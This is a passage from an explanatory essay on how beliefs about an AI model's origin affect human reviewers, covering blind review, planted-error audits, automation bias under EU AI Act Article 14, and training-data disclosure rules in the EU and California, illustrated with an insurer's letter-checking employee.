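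People may respond differently from models, or to a different degree. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), both people and models favoured literary passages labelled "human", and the bias in people was 13.7 percentage points. This suggests that the tendency isn't limited to models, although the readers were judging style rather than looking for errors.

### Hiding the origin

A blind review by an AI judge can be as simple as deleting the model's name from the instructions, but when people do the review, someone has to remove names from files and screens. The company should still record which version wrote each letter so that it can trace the cause of a mistake later.

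Removing the model's name may not be enough if reviewers can recognise its style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested disguising texts by replacing words with synonyms. Thirty people compared texts before and after the change and saw no difference in quality. The AI judges' accuracy changed by different amounts, from a gain of 5.4 percentage points for one to a loss of 2.8 for another. An insurer would have to be more careful, because a near-synonym in a legal letter can change what the company has promised. Simpler disguises may be enough for human reviewers, since the 28 developers in the repair experiment could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help.

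The insurance employee can't do a blind review if her company uses only one model and she knows which one it is. Blinding is practical when several models write the same kind of letter, or when a company is comparing models before buying one.

#### The objection that blinding discards information

A model's origin can be evidence of its faults, so hiding it could make reviewers worse at judging the model's output. Suppose one model gets 2% of its letters wrong and another gets 10% wrong. A reviewer notices an odd phrase of a kind that is three times as common in wrong letters as in right ones. The chance that the letter is wrong is now about 6% if the first model wrote it and 25% if the second did.

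If a missed error is five times as harmful as a false rejection, she should reject any letter with more than about a 17% chance of being wrong, which means approving the first model's letter and rejecting the second's. A reviewer who didn't know which model wrote each letter would put the chance at 16% for both and approve both. So the objection is right that blinding leads to worse decisions when models differ this much and the reviewer knows by how much.

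Suppose both models get 4% of their letters wrong, but the second model's origin leads the employee to think it gets 10% wrong. A letter with the odd phrase has an 11% chance of being wrong whichever model wrote it, so she should approve such letters from both. Instead, she would reject those from the second model, and eight out of nine rejections would be mistakes. A blind reviewer who knew the overall error rate would do better.

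The company can give reviewers most of the useful information by telling them what it has measured about the model instead of who built it. Telling the employee that one in ten of these letters is wrong, usually in the deadline, helps her more than telling her that the model is Chinese, and she can check that claim against her own experience. If the company has no measurements, the manager can use the model's origin to decide which tests to run, while reviewers judge the individual letters without knowing where the model came from.

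The evidence that specific information helps comes only from laypeople. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict who would repay a loan, using advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version used applicants' universities instead of their gender, and attending a women's college counted against an applicant. Explanations of the model's individual predictions didn't help participants notice this indirect bias, and made them more likely to accept it. When the researchers disclosed the bias and how strongly each university was associated with gender, participants made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. Everyone received some disclosure before judging the second set of applicants, so practice may account for part of the change.

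### Judging first and learning the origin afterwards

Reviewers can also record a verdict before they learn an output's origin, then have the chance to revise it. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four security flaws in real software, participants chose between two fixes, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the fixes and an AI the other, and let them choose again.

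Most participants paid no attention to the supposed authorship, but some appeared to switch to the fix they believed a person had written, and a few admitted this bias. Both fixes passed the available tests, so switching was not necessarily harmful. The experiment included only 14 professionals, too few to show much about how they differ from students.

The procedure helps employers by leaving a record. If the insurance employee approves a letter and then rejects it after learning who built the model, her manager can ask what in the letter justified the change. The University of Zurich gives similar advice for AI judges, which is to ask the same question with and without the source. However, the procedure requires a second decision for every output, which may be acceptable for a large claim but not for a routine letter.

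The order in which reviewers receive information matters because they may not reconsider once they have decided. In the cancer experiment, most physicians kept their chosen treatment after learning about the training data. Keeping an earlier decision is useful if the late information is only a developer's name, but harmful if it is a warning that the training data included no similar patients. Hussain and colleagues suggest that designers consider making clinicians review a model's quality before they see its predictions. A sensible compromise would be to show the model's known limits first and the developer's name last.

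### Testing the reviewers and counting fairly

An employer can test whether beliefs about a model's origin affect error detection by planting errors. It could put wrong deadlines into some letters from each model, mix them with unaltered letters and count how many of the errors reviewers catch. Because the employer knows how many errors it planted, it can also tell how many reviewers missed, which it can't do with ordinary errors.

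Suppose that reviewers skim the trusted model's letters and so catch only 75% of the errors planted in them, compared with 95% in the distrusted model's letters. If both models get 4% of their letters wrong, reviewers will find 3.0 errors per 100 letters from the trusted model and 3.8 from the distrusted one. Dividing each figure by its catch rate gives the actual rate of 4 per 100 for both models. The employer would need to plant about 50 errors in each model's letters to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in catch rates.

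Planted errors take time to write and review, and someone must remove them before a letter reaches a customer. They may also be easier to spot than real ones, because a person asked to invent a mistake may choose a glaring one, while a model that misreads a file can produce a letter that is wrong but plausible. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully while it lasts, and the employer might prolong that care by not saying when the test ends.

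Reporting errors per letter reviewed takes almost no extra work and would have corrected the manager's first mistake, since both of her models would show 3.6 errors per 100 letters. But a rate based on few letters is uncertain. If reviewers found three errors in the trusted model's 80 letters, its rate of detectable errors could plausibly be between about 1% and 11%. With 12 errors in 320 letters, the range for the distrusted model would be about 2% to 6.5%. The report should include these ranges, or the manager may read too much into a difference of one or two letters. Dividing by the number reviewed also doesn't correct for reviewers reading one model's letters more carefully or picking out letters that already look suspicious.

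Random audits address how letters are chosen for review. The employer reviews some letters drawn at random from every model and uses only those reviews to compare error rates. It can direct its other reviews wherever it expects the most errors. *Beyond Ads* similarly suggests that public agencies could add more random exploration to how they allocate inspections.

Random reviews find fewer errors than well-targeted ones, and they take a long time to produce a reliable comparison between models. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the insurer would need to review about 620 randomly chosen letters from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 4% from one of 8%. At 20 letters per model a month, that would take more than two and a half years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. At 100 letters per model a month, it would take about six months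 but use half of the manager's 400 monthly reviews. A small insurer may do better to check only for the mistakes that cost customers the most, such as wrong deadlines.

### Automation bias in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

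Article 14 doesn't mention beliefs about a model's origin. Its wording on automation bias plausibly covers an overseer who stops checking output because she trusts the model's developer, since she is over-relying on that output. It doesn't cover an overseer who rejects good output because she distrusts the developer's country, since she is relying on the output too little. One could argue that she has failed to understand the system's abilities, which Article 14 also mentions, but the article doesn't explicitly require overseers to guard against unjustified distrust.

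Under the Act as adopted, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The date that applies to an organisation depends on the version of the Act in force and the category of its system. The high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not drafting letters about burst pipes, so the insurance employee's work probably falls outside Article 14.

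Making overseers aware of a bias may not change their decisions. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that training does not reliably eliminate automation bias, even among experts. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that legislators can't depend on human oversight to make an algorithm safe. It proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a public agency should publish a report with empirical evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit the report to a review open to public participation. An agency could gather some of that evidence by planting errors in outputs, labeling the outputs with different origins, and checking whether overseers catch fewer errors when they trust the named source.

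## What disclosing a model's origins can achieve

So far, the insurance employee has only heard from a colleague that the model is foreign. Her employer could instead give her an accurate statement of the model's origins, and laws in Europe and California now require developers to publish some of the information the employer would need.

Better information ought to lead to better oversight. But a statement about a model's origin will help the employee catch errors only if all of the following are true:

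1. She sees the statement.
2. She understands it.
3. It predicts how the model behaves on her task.
4. It changes what she does.
5. It changes what she does in the right cases, so that she reads more closely where errors are likely and doesn't reject good letters for no reason.

Disclosure has a smaller average effect when some people don't notice the information, understand it or act on it. In the earlier example, an employee who learned that the training data contained few letters about floods caught an average of 6.0 of nine errors instead of 4.3. Suppose the insurer posts this information for 100 employees. If 60 notice it, 45 of them understand it and 30 of those change which letters they read, the average across all 100 rises only to 4.8.

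### Seeing and understanding the statement

Cursor didn't tell customers about the Chinese base model in its launch announcement. Even information that a developer publishes may be hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) that it had searched for the training data summaries that EU law requires and found some only by accident. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. An employee who uses a model inside a letter-drafting program has no reason to visit that page.

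A notice on the screen is harder to miss, but some people still miss it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) put notes about the use of AI at the top of news articles and told 40 participants to read them. Six later said they had missed or skipped the note in at least one session. In the German experiment on chatbots, more than half of the participants couldn't correctly recall what they had read about the data sources.

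People may also misunderstand a statement they read. One note in Prajod and colleagues' experiment said that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", and a participant doubted that their mother would understand this. The label "Chinese" is even less clear, since it could refer to the developer, the servers or the base model. People also do not always understand what they can see for themselves, as most of those who looked at skewed training data noticed no bias in it.

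### Predicting how the model behaves

A model's country of origin is a weak guide to its faults, and its exact version is a better one. Naming the base model can still be useful. If the insurer knew that its letter-drafting program was built on Kimi K2.5, it could look up published independent tests of that model. Those results would be only a rough guide if the seller had trained the model much further, as Cursor did.

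A description of the training data helps here only when it is specific, like the one about floods.

### Changing what people do

People can notice and believe a label without changing how they respond. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label did not make the messages less persuasive.

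The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Within the margin of error, it reduced support by at most 1.7 points, or about 18% of the messages' effect. Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.0 point less than those with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Among older participants, the gap was 3.1 points.

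Although this experiment compared an AI with a person, its result resembles that of the debate experiment, where calling a chatbot Chinese had no detectable effect on persuasion. Participants in both experiments could judge the arguments for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so participants who ignored the label were not making a mistake.

A disclosure might instead prompt people to check. In the news experiment, participants could spend a token to see an article's source. They did so for 31% of articles with no note about AI, 42% of those with a one-line note and 46% of those with a detailed note.

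The notes may not have caused the whole increase. Everyone read the articles without notes first, and the researchers had told them that tokens were limited, so they had a reason to save tokens for later articles. Eight participants said they had used one because they had reached the last article. When participants explained why they had checked, they also mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust. A token revealed only the name of a news organisation and a headline, so participants could learn little from checking about whether an article was accurate.

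The detailed note listed what the AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust in lifestyle articles still fell from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but trust in political articles did not. After reading detailed notes, 28% of participants chose to subscribe to the outlet, compared with 50% when there was no note, but with so few people this difference could be chance. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants in the final analysis preferred the detailed note to the one-line version. People may want information that makes them trust a product less, and a company that measures success by trust would be tempted to leave that information out.

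A label's effect can also depend on what it is attached to. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied 60 high school students in Henan, China. Simple AI labels raised the students' trust in automated accounts that replied to posts, but lowered their trust in news and their willingness to share it. Detailed labels strongly reduced sharing.

### Changing it in the right cases

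Telling people how accurate a model is may help them more than telling them where it came from. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They could earn a bonus for a correct final answer.

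The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three cases out of five. They told some participants the AI's accuracy and hid it from others.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Final guesses right, accuracy hidden | Final guesses right, accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
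| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people expected it to be right about 60% of the time, so they followed a bad adviser almost as often as a good one. When its accuracy was shown, they switched to the worst adviser's advice about a third less often, and to the best adviser's about as often as before. A statement about the AI's origin might not have reduced reliance on the bad advisers in particular.

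It is less clear that they got more answers right. Among participants who didn't know how bad the worst adviser was, final guesses were five percentage points less accurate than first guesses. Accuracy didn't drop among those who did know, and Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the information restored people's accuracy to its original level. But the two groups were made up of different people. The informed group's first guesses happened to be worse, and both groups' final guesses were equally accurate. The clearest gain in correct answers came with the middling adviser.

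Even with this information, people also relied too little on the best adviser. Always following it would have made them right 60% of the time, but the final answers of participants who knew its accuracy were right only 46% of the time. They were about 60% confident in their own guesses, though only about 37% of those guesses were right, so the AI didn't seem any better to them than their own judgement. Showing people their own accuracy alongside the AI's may therefore work better. For example, an insurer that plants errors in letters could tell each employee what share of the errors she caught.

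No study seems to have compared the effects of an accuracy figure and an origin statement for the same model. The participants were also members of the public with no file to consult. They learned the AI's exact score on the five cases in front of them, whereas an employer can only estimate how a model will do on next week's letters.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty has applied to new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

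Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine providers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the EU has also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight.

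The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers the provider's identity, the rough amount of each type of data, the sources of the data, and how the provider handled copyright and illegal content. It doesn't require providers to reveal the exact mix of sources, because this could expose trade secrets. The template also doesn't cover how well the model works.

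A company that modifies another company's model enough to count as a provider itself must name the original model in its summary, but only has to describe the data it added. If Cursor modified Kimi K2.5 enough to count as the provider of Composer 2, it would have to name Kimi K2.5 in a summary for the European market.

Developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published no meaningful summaries for their newest models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries from any developer by 12 January 2026. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. In August the Lab had found a summary from only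 one Chinese company, MiniMax, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, gave developers of generative AI systems available to Californians until 1 January 2026 to post a high-level description of their training data. The law provides no template, but the description must cover who supplied or owns the data, when the developer collected them, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how they serve the system's intended purpose. The last requirement could be useful to an overseer, because the maker of a letter-drafting tool, for example, would have to explain how its data relate to drafting letters. But AB 2013, like Article 53, doesn't require developers to report how often their systems are wrong.

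### What a user could learn from one summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. If the insurance employee's letters came from GPT-6 Astra, she could learn the following from the summary.

| What she might want to know | What OpenAI disclosed | Use in checking a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the model? | OpenAI Ireland Ltd, Dublin | None |
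| Did OpenAI build it on an earlier model? | No | Little, though it rules out a hidden foreign base model |
| How much text did it learn from? | More than 10 trillion tokens | None |
| How recent are the data? | Collected up to 6 August 2026 | Some, because she should check any rule that changed later |
| Does it know her language? | Strong English coverage and "substantial representation" of official EU languages | Little, without figures for each language |
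| Did it learn from insurance letters? | Professionals created examples of "real-world knowledge work" | None, without knowing which professions |
| How often is it wrong? | Nothing | None |

The provider's address could mislead her. It is correct, but someone who read nothing else might think that GPT-6 Astra was an Irish model.

She learns little from the reported amount of text because the template has only three size bands. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that SmolLM3, a small open model, is in the same top band as the leading commercial models. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so A.X K2, trained on 8.2 trillion, would fall in the same band as a model trained on a few thousand times fewer.

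OpenAI names only one data set, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and doesn't specify which edition. It describes the websites it crawled itself by category, such as "legal and government resources". The template requires large companies to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. OpenAI might reply that the Commission's notice also describes this list as a summary in "narrative form". In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled.

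OpenAI discloses that it trained the model partly on text from its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, and from other companies' models, which it doesn't name. A reader therefore can't tell whether any of that text came from a Chinese model.

The section on user data is more informative. OpenAI may train its models on what individuals type into ChatGPT, depending on their settings. An employee who has pasted a customer's letter into her personal account would want to know this, though it wouldn't help her find a wrong deadline.

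The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which covers how easily people can find, understand and act on the information. Of the 64 summaries it had graded, 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tencent and the Chinese company MiniMax received a C. All seven summaries with an A+ came from smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias.

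The grades are rough. For example, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) assesses an earlier OpenAI summary and gives its section on private data 27% for completeness but 100% for usefulness. The grades also don't show whether a summary is true. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it doesn't check individual works in the training data.

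### Who can use a disclosure

The Commission's notice describes how these summaries could help copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer may have used, companies that build products on a model, and researchers. It doesn't mention people who, like the employee, check a model's output.

Some of those readers could still help her indirectly. The Commission expects companies that build on a model to use the summary to judge how diverse the data are and to correct for gaps. If the seller of the letter-drafting program learned that the base model was trained on little Dutch text, it could test the program on Dutch letters and tell the insurer which mistakes to expect. The employee would then get a warning, which would be far more useful to her than a description of trillions of tokens. OpenAI's summary gives no figures for any language, so it is too vague to prompt such testing.

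An ordinary chatbot user has less time than the employee and nobody to pass on a warning. A short statement of what the chatbot often gets wrong, shown when the user asks about that subject, would probably be more useful to them than any account of its origins. Professional overseers can use more detail, such as error rates for different kinds of letter, because they handle many similar outputs and can plan their checks. Their manager also needs to know the model's origin to decide what to test, even if the overseers aren't told it.

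Researchers need details that most people wouldn't care about. If they knew which edition of Common Crawl a developer had used, they could search it for particular websites or errors. Regulators can also demand information that a company doesn't publish. A developer may have good reason to keep its exact mix of data from competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to a regulator that is bound to protect trade secrets.

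### Reasons that don't depend on better oversight

Even if disclosure never helped anyone catch an error, there would be good reasons to require it.

Disclosing a model's origins can help hold companies accountable. If a customer loses her claim because a letter gave the wrong deadline, she may need to know which companies had a part in producing the letter. A mandatory disclosure form also makes a false claim about a model's origins riskier. Readers of HUMAIN's announcement had to work out that a "100% Saudi" model came from a Chinese developer. In the EU, a provider that leaves a base model out of its summary risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

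Disclosure can also help authors protect their copyright, since they can't object or ask for payment if they don't know that a developer has used their work. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking its users' comments to train Claude, but the Lab found nothing in Anthropic's training data summary about which websites it had used. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that without proper summaries, privacy watchdogs can't judge whether developers may have trained models on sensitive personal data.

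People may also care about a model's origin for reasons unrelated to its quality. The teacher in Shanghai chose Doubao to support "our own team", not because of a mistaken belief about its accuracy. Someone else might refuse to pay a company whose politics they dislike. People can act on these preferences only if they know who made the model.

The main objection to disclosure is that a true statement can encourage prejudice. A reviewer who learns that a model is Chinese might start rejecting good letters, which would harm the customers waiting for them. Disclosure can also make people trust a developer too much, since some people trusted a system more just because they read that information about it would be available.

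These risks matter most when people judge individual outputs, while the argument from choice applies when they choose a product. The insurer could therefore name the developer in its contracts and on its website, where customers and managers can take it into account, and leave the name off the screen where employees approve letters. Employees could still look it up. This would satisfy most of the case for disclosure without reminding employees of the model's nationality every time they approve a letter.

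### A notice for the insurance employee

An insurer that does want to tell its reviewers about a model's origin could put it in a notice like this one, in which all the details are invented:

> You are checking letters drafted by version 4.2 of our letter program. Before we introduced this version, we checked 600 of its letters at random and found that 24 (4%) were wrong. The true rate is probably between 2.7% and 5.9%. We found errors in 12 of the 120 letters about floods and 12 of the other 480. Half the errors were wrong deadlines. The model may not know about rules that changed after 6 August. Check every deadline against the customer's file, read letters about floods in full, and report any errors to the claims desk. An Irish company sells the program, which uses a Chinese developer's model. It runs on our own servers in Dublin. Follow the link for more about the tests and the training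 data.

The case is strongest for the lines about floods and deadlines. In this example, 10% of flood letters are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others, so reading a flood letter closely should reveal about four times as many errors as reading another letter closely. In the experiment on loan decisions, a specific disclosure helped laypeople correct for a biased model, which suggests that people can use such information. But no study has shown that it helps professionals catch more errors, and one experiment suggests that people may be less alarmed by a fault if they have been warned about it.

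Telling the employee what to do addresses a problem seen in the cancer experiment, where physicians lost confidence in a prediction but mostly kept the treatment they had chosen. Anik and Bunt also recommend giving people a next step, though they haven't tested the idea.

The lie-detection experiment gives some support for including the overall error rate, at least when a model is worse than people expect. But a rate of 4% might reassure the employee so much that she starts skimming, so the notice describes where the errors are immediately after giving the rate. It also gives the version number, because the test results may no longer apply once the supplier changes the model.

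There is no good evidence that the line about the Irish seller and the Chinese developer will help her catch errors. It serves accountability and choice, and the insurer could move it behind the link. The location of the servers, however, addresses a specific worry about customers' data that she couldn't settle by reading letters.

Most of the evidence for a short notice that links to the details is about what people say they want. In the news experiment, 8 of the 11 participants who preferred a one-line note suggested adding a way to see more.

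An insurer could test the notice by planting errors in some letters and randomly assigning its reviewers to see the whole notice, the notice without the line about origin, or no notice. If reviewers who saw the whole notice caught as many errors as those who saw it without the line, but rejected more good letters, the insurer should remove the line.
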